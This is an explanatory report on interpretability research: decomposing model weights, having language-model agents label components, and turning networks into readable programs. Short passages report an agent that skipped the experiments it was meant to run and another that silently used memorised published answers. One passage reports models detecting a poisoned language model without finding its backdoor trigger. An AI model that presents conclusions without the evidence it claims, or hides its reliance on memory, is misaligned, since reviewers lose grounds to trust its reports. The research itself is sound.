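The researchers tested VPD on their own language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, but not the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. VPD had 38,912 pieces available and used 9,972. On average, 205 of these were important at each position, or about 2% of those in use.

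The main measure of quality is the loss on text the model hasn't seen. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The original model's loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7%.

| Pieces left on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
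| Important pieces, the rest under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Pretraining compute recovered is the percentage of the original model's training compute that had been used when its loss matched the decomposed model's. A value of 12% means that the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12,000 of its 100,000 training steps. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later on, so even a 0.01 increase in loss means that 18% of the compute is not recovered.

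When the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the typical probability falls only from 6.7% to 5.3%, but for the model this is equivalent to losing nearly nine tenths of its training compute. The rows with only the important pieces matter most for building modules, because a module would leave out the other pieces. The 82% in the second row mostly confirms that the pieces add up to the original weights.

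Few other methods report this number. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10% when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers a similar share while decomposing every layer, but the model it decomposes is tiny. The two percentages are only loosely comparable because they depend on how efficiently each original model was trained.

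### What the adversary can break

The decomposition holds up against a short adversarial search for damaging ways to ablate supposedly unimportant pieces, but not against a long one. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 10.8, so the ablations found after 160 steps made the model much worse than blind guessing.

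Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but argue that perfect robustness is the wrong goal. Suppose 100 unused pieces each add a little noise to the output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, so that the noise normally cancels. An adversary could switch off the 50 negative pieces and shift the output by +0.5, even though none of the pieces was doing anything useful. To make this harder, the evaluation uses the same values of r for every text in a batch, so an adversary can't tune them to one text. How much robustness is enough remains an open question, which the researchers suggest approaching by asking which ablations people would really perform.

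A translation module would have to include every piece that is important for any of thousands of sentences. Most of those pieces would be unimportant for any given sentence, and they would have to do no harm while switched on. If they did, the module might fail to translate any of the sentences, even if the decomposition correctly explained how the model handles each one separately.

The team's study of a single prediction shows how misleading a weaker test can be. After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. Switching off all but six pieces raises this to 0.895. Four of the six seem to carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two detect the verb and make an object pronoun more likely. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". They look like a small pronoun module, and random masks on the other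 pieces leave the probability at 0.969, but adversarial masks reduce it to below 0.0005.

When the researchers required robustness to adversarial masks, they had to keep 150 pieces, and even then the probability under such masks was only 0.443. The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict other words. That might be acceptable in a part that always runs alone, but it would be a problem if somebody combined it with other parts of the same model.

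### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers of their model at once, limiting the number of active parts, and measuring how much the loss rose. It rose less with VPD than with either ordinary or cross-layer transcoders, whether the researchers counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer or active parameters. But the comparison favoured VPD because it measures the model's final output, which VPD was trained on, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations.

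VPD lost its general advantage once the transcoders were retrained on the final output as well. With 16 active latents per layer, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. These transcoders had trained on clean inputs, the activations that the original model would have passed to each layer. When the inputs instead contained errors from earlier transcoders, transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on inputs with errors did badly on clean ones. VPD raised the loss by between about 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting. Modules taken from a model would also receive slightly wrong inputs from one another, so this stability may matter more than the best score in one setting.

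Transcoders are more consistent than VPD. When the researchers repeated VPD with different random seeds, the write directions of the best-matching pieces had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.13 for untrained pieces and 0.81 for ordinary transcoders trained layer by layer. Identical directions would score 1. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, two teams could split the same model into different but equally valid sets of pieces.

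VPD's pieces are about as easy to interpret as latents from transcoders trained layer by layer. In a standard test, a language model sees several texts and has to find the only one on which a piece isn't important. The pieces scored about as well as the latents, provided the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. Another language model wrote short labels for the 10,000 most active pieces.

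VPD also decomposes attention, which has been difficult for activation-based methods. In the model's second layer, one piece responds to the word "it", and another responds to newlines and the ends of texts. A pair of pieces spread over several attention heads directs attention to the most recent tokens, and ablating the pair's query piece sharply reduced that attention. Researchers usually attribute this behaviour to a single head. An extraction method that treats each head as a unit would probably miss part of it.

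### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six pieces in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but not to the same character elsewhere. In one of these pieces, they kept the read direction v and replaced the write direction u with the one that makes the model predict the letter "o". The edit required no training, and the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

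The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small adjustment to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but text elsewhere more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. Goodfire calls the hand edit's unwanted effects similarly low but acknowledges a gap in performance. The researchers chose emoticons because a few of the model's pieces seemed to handle nothing else, and they call the example cherry-picked. However, the LoRA's training examples were passages where the emoticon piece was important, so fine-tuning relied on the decomposition to find its data. Hand edits may therefore be most useful for behaviours that nobody has labelled examples of.

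### From thousands of pieces to one module

A single piece is much too small to be a useful module. A module for choosing between "his" and "her" would need at least the 150 pieces from the princess example, plus any that other sentences require. The set for "The prince lost" has 160 pieces, 95 of which are also in the princess set. Some pieces would have to go into nearly every module, such as the two that direct attention to recent tokens, which are important at more than 96% of positions.

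VPD includes a clustering step to combine pieces, including pieces from different matrices and layers. It starts with each piece in its own group and keeps merging pairs of groups, mostly those whose merger lowers the cost

cost = Σ sᵢ · (log₂ k + α · rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of pieces in it. The cost is roughly the length of a description of what the model uses at each position. The first part, log₂ k, is the price of naming a group, and the second is the price of writing out its contents. Merging two pieces saves a name wherever both are important, but adds an irrelevant piece to the description wherever only one is.

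The setting α decides how much overlap a merger requires. If two pieces are important equally often, and each is important in a fraction c of the cases where the other is, merging lowers the cost when

α < (c / (1 − c)) · (log₂ k) / 2

With 10,000 groups, (log₂ k) / 2 is about 6.6. If α has that value, two pieces merge when they coincide more than half the time, but at α = 60 they must coincide about 90% of the time. So α largely determines how big the groups are, and the researchers did not tune it carefully.

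The clustering found some sensible groups. One combines pieces from two attention layers that all respond to opening angle brackets, and another has four pieces for opening brackets, quotation marks and the beginnings of links. Each group has only a few pieces and is far from a whole skill. The method also considers only whether pieces are important at the same position in the text, so it can't connect a piece used at an earlier word with one used at a later word, a combination that attention often involves. Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used the groups in their own analysis because they found single pieces clear enough.

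The decomposition doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the model either. The 205 pieces that matter at a typical position contain fewer than 0.8 million numbers, less than 3% of the original matrices. Using only those would take much less computation, although with a loss of 2.94. But finding out which 205 to use requires running the original model and then the causal-importance function. Based on its published dimensions, that function has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight for each training token), training the function alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model.

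A user who wants one module may not need to decompose the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest running VPD on a subset of the data, such as text from one field, to recover only the components that matter for that subset. This could take considerably less compute and comes closer to extracting a skill, but they have not tried it.

### Larger models since

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes one weight matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Qwen-3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, is the largest model that anyone has partly decomposed in this way. An autoencoder learns features of the activations, and each feature switches one rank-one piece of the matrix on or off. Unlike VPD, which compares the output of the whole model, this method trains the pieces to reproduce only the output of their own matrix, so the training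 signal doesn't have to pass through dozens of later layers.

In the odd-one-out test, where guessing gives 0.20, their pieces scored 0.62 on Gemma and 0.57 on Qwen. VPD scored 0.20 and 0.22, no better than chance. They also deleted pieces chosen for their effect on a particular feature. In Qwen, the intended feature changed only about 5% as much as all the others did, though this ratio was 6.7 times as high as when they deleted random pieces.

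Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, on single matrices, so the comparison doesn't show how well its developers could make it work on a large model. Their own method also has fewer constraints. It omits VPD's ablation terms, which they found had mixed or harmful effects, and its training objective doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights. A modified transcoder did about as well as their main method on Qwen in the odd-one-out test. They argue that such a transcoder is itself a special case of weight decomposition, which would make the two approaches less distinct than Bushnaq and colleagues suggest.

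Cao and colleagues have also decomposed a complete model, GPT-2 small, splitting its 72 matrices into 442,368 pieces. They used the pieces to study how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Inside the attention heads already known to be involved, they found pieces that match the known steps, such as detecting that a name has appeared twice. Removing one pair of pieces from the weights strongly suppressed the attention pattern that steers the model away from repeating "John". But some pieces were broader than the step they belong to, and several remain only partly understood. The search was also limited to a few heads that other researchers had identified, and no such earlier work exists for most of the skills that people might want as modules.

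## AI systems that label components and test the labels

Once a method has split a model into pieces, someone has to find out what each piece does. At ten minutes per piece and 1,800 working hours a year, one person would need eleven months to describe the 9,972 pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues got from their tiny model. The same person would need 28 years for the 307,200 neurons of the GPT-2 model in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and about 1,480 years for the 16 million latents of the autoencoder that covered a single layer of GPT-4. Ten minutes is also optimistic, since it leaves hardly any time to test the description. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions, usually called labels, and test them too.

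### Writing a label and scoring it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the basic procedure. They recorded how strongly each GPT-2 neuron activated on each token of many texts. GPT-4 was then given excerpts that activated a neuron and wrote a short label for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Finally, a language model given only the label and a text predicted the neuron's activation on every token.

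The score is the Pearson correlation between the actual activations a and the predicted ones s:

score = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

where ā and s̄ are the averages. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron score about 0. Here is an invented example for the film label.

| Token | Actual activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| film | 9 | 8 |
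| actor | 6 | 8 |
| song | 0 | 4 |
| train | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 3 and 4, the numerator is 60, and the two sums in the denominator are 72 and 64. The score is 60 / √(72 · 64), or 0.88.

This high score of 0.88 depends heavily on who chooses the test texts. Suppose the neuron also activates at strength 9 on "goal" in football reports, where the label leads the second model to predict 0. Adding this one token to the test would lower the score to 0.45. The score also doesn't reflect scale. Doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged, but a replacement neuron with twice the original output would probably disrupt the layers after it.

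GPT-4's labels were worse than people's. They improved when OpenAI had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise each label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. According to The Decoder, the method also worked less well on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. This makes it less promising for labelling a frontier model neuron by neuron.

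### Cheaper scores and vague labels

Latents from sparse autoencoders are easier to label than neurons, but there are far more of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheaper version of the procedure, built for two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The language model Llama 3.1 70B writes each label from 40 short excerpts in which the latent is active. At the paper's prices, labelling a million latents costs about $200.

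Scoring labels by simulation, which means predicting activations, is expensive, so detection and fuzzing use easier questions. In detection, a language model reads the label and decides which of several excerpts activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

| Scoring method | Cost per 100,000 latents with Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
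|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At the Llama prices, labelling the 16 million latents would cost about $3,200, and scoring the labels by detection would cost about $94,000. Price is therefore no longer the main obstacle to labelling at this scale.

Fuzzing and detection scores agree only partly with simulation scores, which take more compute to produce. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.61 between them. But people's ratings of 81 labels, collected by Paulo and colleagues, agreed slightly better with fuzzing (0.69) than with simulation (0.60) or detection (0.59). The scoring model might also find the right answers without using the label, for instance from the way the marks are placed in fuzzing. *Scoring Explanations Without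 Reading Them* (2026) examines such shortcuts and includes a control for detection, which has no marks. One scorer was right 80% of the time with the correct labels but only 50%, no better than guessing, with labels shuffled between latents, so it was relying on the labels in that test.

The choice of excerpts affects the label as well as the score. When Paulo and colleagues showed the labelling model only the excerpts with the strongest activations, it wrote short, specific labels that missed many weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths produced labels that covered more cases, but some were too broad to be informative. Tests that use only strong activations can't show whether a label misses weaker ones.

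Even a label with a good detection score may be too vague to rebuild a component from. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical latent is active in fewer than one in 10,000 excerpts. Suppose someone using the label correctly classifies 80% of active excerpts and 80% of inactive ones. In a million excerpts, 100 of them active, they would flag 80 correctly and about 200,000 by mistake. A component built from this label would switch on by mistake about 2,500 times for every time it switched on correctly. A stricter reading of the label would reduce these mistakes but miss more of the active excerpts.

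Some latents have no simple label of this kind. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. They therefore also tested labels for what a latent does to the output. They changed the latent's activation, had the model generate text, and measured whether the new text made the label easier to guess. Many latents with poor labels for their inputs had better ones for their effects. Anyone rebuilding a component as a module needs both kinds of label, because the module has to respond to the right inputs and have the right effect on the output.

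### Agents that run experiments

In these procedures, people decide beforehand which texts the language model sees. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses its own inputs, runs tests and revises its description of the component. Researchers at MIT built early interpretability agents and a benchmark for them, *FIND* (2023).

Nobody has a correct answer for a real neuron, so FIND uses functions whose structure is known from the start. These include numerical functions, operations on strings and artificial neurons that respond to a concept, and some contain added noise or irregular regions. The agent can only try inputs and see the outputs. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes how an agent might try "tree", "happiness" and "car" on an artificial neuron, notice a strong response to "car", and then compare cars with planes and boats. The benchmark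 checks the agent's description against the true one, or runs the agent's code and compares its outputs with the function's.

The agents beat earlier methods but failed to describe almost half the functions accurately. They usually got the general behaviour right but missed irregular regions, probably because they tried too few inputs there. Starting them with relevant inputs helped considerably, so their first observations limited what they discovered later. The MIT team concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretation reliably.

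### Current models against known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on parts of actual transformers. Its benchmark has 84 small circuits with 163 attention heads and MLP layers. Each circuit was built to carry out a short program for a task such as counting or sorting. Further training made the networks' weights look more natural but kept each part of the program in its place, so the researchers know what every component does.

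The HyVE system works on one component at a time. Its agent plans what to observe, writes and runs the code, and proposes a hypothesis. It then tests the hypothesis with an intervention such as ablation or patching. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to a total of three hypotheses. Finally, it assigns the component one of five roles, describes it in words, and states what the whole circuit does. The agent does this without help, except that people supply the circuit and a library of tools.

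| Model | Roles right | Description score (0 to 1) | Whole tasks right | Code runs without errors | Cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | $0.92 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | Run on own hardware |

The percentages for roles are less impressive than they look, because one role accounts for 72 of the 163 components and an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The description score is more relevant to rebuilding. Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the researchers kept the lower grade.

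A partly right description can still be useless as a specification. One circuit computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. An MLP layer marks each x with 1 and everything else with 0, and an attention head averages the marks. The agent described the head almost correctly but wrongly added that it attends more to the x's. The head weights all tokens so far equally. For the input "c x a", the correct outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. A head that gave each x double weight would output 0, 2/3 and 1/2.

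The stronger models rarely proposed a hypothesis that their observations didn't support. They more often went wrong when testing their hypotheses. People rated whether each planned experiment would test its hypothesis on a scale from 0 to 2, giving GPT-5.4 an average of 1.71 and Claude 1.24. But nearly half of GPT-5.4's code runs failed, so many of its good plans produced no evidence. The agent planned to test the head in the fraction circuit by switching it off and seeing whether the output suffered. That can show that the head matters, but can't distinguish equal attention from extra attention to the x's.

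Without a fixed procedure, an agent may skip the experiment. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model. It intervened on the network in only 15 of them. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. It still identified as many whole tasks correctly as HyVE did. An agent can therefore confirm its first guess and be right about the circuit without having any evidence about the components.

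The researchers also tried a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, on ten components linked to adding three numbers. Claude described eight correctly and two partly, GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly, and Gemini described one correctly and two partly. Gemini tended to assume that a component whose output pointed to the right answer must be causing it, although switching off several such components changed almost nothing. In one of its better results, Claude first guessed that one head was a main carrier of the third number, but removing the head had no effect. It then guessed that the head was a backup, and found that removing it lowered accuracy once two other heads were off.

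Running the whole benchmark cost between $34 and $148 with the three commercial models, or roughly 20 to 90 cents per component. For the 9,972 pieces of the small decomposed model, that would be about $2,000 to $9,000. For 16 million latents it would be $3 million to $15 million, so developers would probably label most components cheaply and save the agents for those that a module needs. (These are rough projections, since a latent may take more or less work than an attention head.)

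### Answers the agent may already know

Tests on well-known circuits may overstate how well agents analyse natural models, because the agents may have read the published answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits, including the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. When they asked the model about this circuit without any experiments, it listed the individual heads and their roles from memory. During the analysis, it never mentioned that it recognised the task. For another circuit, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

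To test whether the agent used its experimental results, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into them. Its accuracy on the Mary-and-John circuit hardly changed at first but fell sharply when noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so memory doesn't explain all of its accuracy. But across the six circuits, the agent did no better overall than the same model reading a fixed set of results in a single pass, even though the agent averaged 14 tool calls per component.

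The published answers weren't always right either. Other researchers had described one head in a small model as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head more accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the published description.

The researchers therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's output. They used this to check whether an agent had grouped the heads sensibly. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and separate, and a score below 0 means the heads would fit better in other groups. On the Mary-and-John circuit, the human experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's 0.03 on average, and random groups −0.28. The test shows whether one part can stand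 in for another, which a module builder needs to know, but it doesn't check the wording of a label.

### Reading the weights directly

Newer models can sometimes identify what a small network does without running it. Willison (2026) describes *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which Rikiya Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra can read and change a network's weights when given them as plain text. But a network's shape can reveal what it does. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs suggest CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

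*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) shuffled networks' weights to test whether models were identifying the networks by shape alone. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could tell almost perfectly which game a network played, but dropped to chance when the weights were shuffled, so they must have used more than the shape. Two models also translated a network that plays the game Breakout into Python code that chose the same action in all 49,189 game states tested. This is the most exact description any of these studies produced, but Astra had written that network's weights itself, and the result resembled a compiled program. A network that learned from data may not translate as exactly.

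Astra did less well at explaining hidden behaviour. In ten out of ten runs it picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training, and in seven out of ten it picked out one poisoned afterwards. But it never found the trigger for the malicious behaviour or described the behaviour itself. The study concludes that current models mostly read the layout of a network's input layer, which is far from understanding the whole network.

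Training a model to read weights can produce the same kind of false success as a bad label score. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to predict the output of tiny transformers from their weights and an input. At first, the model learned a shortcut through the input tokens and ignored the weight matrices. With the calculation broken into steps, it reached 99% accuracy on transformers it hadn't seen, but these had only one layer and vectors of eight numbers.

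### Errors in thousands of labels

Labelling errors partly cancel when someone only wants a rough count of the components that deal with French, because components wrongly counted offset those wrongly left out. Someone building a module can tolerate fewer errors. If a module needs 150 correct labels, like the 150 pieces in the pronoun example, and each label has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%. For ten labels with a 79% chance each, it is 9%. A wrong label on a redundant component may do no harm, but nobody can tell beforehand which errors will be harmless.

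Small numerical errors can cancel if they are independent. When 100 rebuilt components each add an error of about 0.01 in a random direction, the total error is typically about 0.1. If all the errors go in the same direction, the total is about 1. Labels from one language model are likely to share errors, because the model is given the same kind of excerpts for each component. Gemini's seven wrong descriptions of Llama components, for instance, came largely from treating correlation as causation. Collecting more labels from the same model won't average out these shared errors.

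A correct summary of the whole circuit doesn't show that the errors in the component labels cancelled out either. Gemini identified 83% of the tasks in the benchmark but scored 0.59 on the components, and Claude Code identified some tasks without examining the network. None of these studies rebuilt a natural model from its labels and measured the combined error.

People can still check a random sample. Checking 300 labels at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. If a fifth of them are wrong, the sample estimates the error rate for the whole set to within about five percentage points. It doesn't identify the wrong labels outside the sample, so anyone building a module has to examine the labels it depends on, including whether each experiment could have proved the label wrong. Khan and colleagues recommend using agents as assistants to researchers for now, and keeping failed or unfinished experiments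 visible so that people can review them.

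## Replacing components with readable programs

A program that describes a component is easier to test than a written label, which people can read in more than one way. Anyone can run the program on new inputs and compare its outputs with the component's, or replace the component with it and measure how much worse the model performs. If the model performs nearly as well, the program could also become part of a module.

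### From a small network to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which appears to be the first method that turns a trained network into Python without human help. Max Tegmark, a co-author, had proposed with Steve Omohundro that extracted code be run only when it comes with a proof.

MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state h from each step to the next:

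hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here x is the input, y is the output, and f and g are small MLPs. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly. Many different sets of weights produce the same outputs, so MIPS then converts the weights to an equivalent but simpler set, with as many zeros and whole numbers as it can.

MIPS next works out what the hidden states stand for. In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states form four tight clusters. MIPS treats each cluster as one of the four combinations of two bits, which turn out to be the output digit and the carry. In other tasks, the hidden states lie on a regular grid and stand for integers. For example, hidden states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are separated by multiples of 1.5, so they can be rewritten as 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2.

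The network's behaviour now fits in a lookup table. For binary addition, the table's entries depend only on how many of the two digits and the old carry are 1.

| Number of ones | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Finally, MIPS looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table. The output digit is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1, and the new carry is 1 when their sum is more than 1. People use the same procedure to add binary numbers on paper, but nobody had given it to MIPS. Michaud and colleagues then proved, with some manual work, that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing could not have established for the network.

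The benchmark has 62 tasks on lists of bits or integers, such as adding up the last three numbers. MIPS solved 32, producing for each a program that made no mistakes on the test data. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to guess each rule from a short example and had three attempts, solved 30. Thirteen tasks were solved only by MIPS, 11 only by GPT-4 Turbo, and 19 by neither.

The benchmark includes only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so in the 30 tasks where MIPS failed, the network had learned the task but MIPS could not extract a program from it. One of these tasks was finding the largest number so far, which takes a single line of Python. Some networks were so noisy that a few entries in the lookup table were wrong and no simple formula fitted. Others, such as the network that had to find the most frequent number, stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot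 represent.

Small algorithmic tasks suit MIPS. Their inputs are discrete, so the network needs only a limited number of states. Each question has one right answer, so the search can require perfect accuracy. The networks are also small enough for MIPS to work out which cluster stands for which bits by trying every assignment. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four. Each network is trained for one task, so MIPS doesn't have to separate one skill from others. Summarising a letter, by contrast, has no single right answer, and a language model doing it has far more states than anyone could list.

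### Transformers built for extraction

Extending this approach to transformers is difficult because of superposition. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by changing the architecture. In its Discrete Transformer, the running vector is a list of numbers. A component appends a new number and never changes the existing ones, so two features can't share a position.

The components are restricted too. An attention head can copy only one number from one position. Each MLP is split into tiny networks that each read two numbers and output one. During training, a component first reads a weighted mixture of everything on the list. A setting called the temperature then falls from 10 to 0.1, which gradually narrows the mixture to specific inputs.

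After training, each part is simple enough to identify separately. For an attention head, the method checks whether the head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest recent number. For a tiny MLP, a search program tries formulas until one fits the recorded inputs and outputs. The method then works backwards from the output and collects the parts that contribute to it. This takes a few minutes to several tens of minutes per model.

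One network learned to say whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. If x is the current bit and p the previous one, the extracted program computes

v = 3.57 · (p − 0.41) · (x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p

Few people would recognise the task from this expression. Multiplying it out gives roughly x + p − 2xp, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The program was already exact enough, but it needed this algebraic simplification to be readable.

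The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 integer tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. The Discrete Transformer fell short of perfect on binary addition, with 99% accuracy. It also handled five tasks with decimal numbers, such as a moving average, which MIPS cannot do. Most of the tasks came from the MIPS benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues left out benchmark tasks whose rules their formula search could not express.

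These constraints limit what the model can learn, and Zhang and colleagues say the design deliberately "trades expressivity for interpretability". With two inputs per tiny MLP, a small model failed to learn whether the number of ones among the last three bits is odd. Its typical error was 0.47, hardly better than always answering one half. Allowing three inputs solved the problem, but wider MLPs make it harder to search for formulas. Because a head copies only one number, a calculation that draws on many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. The main experiments used lists of ten numbers and models of one or two layers. Developers would also have to train such a model from scratch, so the method can't be applied to an existing general model.

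### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Programs can sometimes be extracted from a transformer without changing its architecture. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers with the same architecture as GPT-2. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer, such as selecting positions and averaging over them.

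The researchers first translate the network exactly into a program, which is possible if a linear operation can replace the step that rescales the vectors in each layer. The program is very large because it has a separate variable for every route information can take through the network. With 12 heads per layer, the first layer would turn two variables, the token and its position, into 27. Each head in the second layer would then need 27 × 27 = 729 rules for selecting positions. The researchers therefore delete every part whose removal hardly changes the output, and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "select positions with the same token". They accept a program if it agrees with the network at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

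Decompilation often produced short programs, including one that finds the most common symbol by counting and one that checks brackets. But it worked only for networks that could handle longer inputs than those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues suggest that the other networks use more entangled mechanisms that don't resemble a program. If so, better tools won't always help, because some networks contain no short program to find.

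The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote by hand is an extreme case of a network that contains a program, and two models translated it perfectly into Python. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, while a network trained in the usual way uses nearly all of them. Astra also wrote networks to recognise handwritten digits, a task without an obvious program. These used rules about strokes and loops and were right 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave the right answer 82% of the time, and a trained network of the same size as Astra's did so 97% of the time. Some of what a trained network has learned may therefore be hard to express as rules that a person could read.

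### Programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replace small parts of pretrained language models one at a time. For each attention head, they look for a Python program that takes a sentence and predicts the head's attention pattern, which is the table of weights showing how much each token attends to every other token.

The researchers first record the head's attention pattern on short, simple stories from the TinyStories collection. They put a summary of the strongest weights into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. For one head in GPT-2's first layer, the summary shows nearly every token attending to itself, with weights such as 0.998. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a program from the summary, and the program may use standard tools for grammatical analysis. The researchers run the program, score it, and show Claude the sentences on which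 it did best and worst. Claude revises the program once, and the researchers keep the version that does better on held-out sentences.

The score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Pᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Pᵢⱼ)

where A is the real pattern, P is the program's, and the sums run over all pairs of tokens. Suppose that a token gives weight 0.8 to the first word of a sentence and 0.2 to a name, while the program gives 1 to the first word and 0 to the name. The smaller values are 0.8 and 0, which add up to 0.8. The larger ones are 1 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2. The score is 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. So a score of 0.67 means that the program puts 80% of the attention in the right place, which is better than the number may suggest.

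The missing 20% can still determine the head's output. Suppose the head carries the value 0 from the first word and 5 from the name. Its real output is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1, but with the program it is 0. If both values were 5, the output would be 5 either way. The IoU is 0.67 in both cases because it doesn't depend on these values.

The library contains 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, and cost about $150 in API fees. That is about 9 cents per head, less than half the lowest rate for the agents that Khan and colleagues tested. The paper's abstract reports that the programs fit with a median IoU as high as 70%, while the main text and an appendix report different averages for what seems to be the same measure.

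| Model | Heads | Head's own program (appendix) | Best program in the library (appendix) | Best program in the library (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.79 |

(All figures are mean IoU. The fourth model, BERT, reads text in both directions, and its heads were much harder to fit.)

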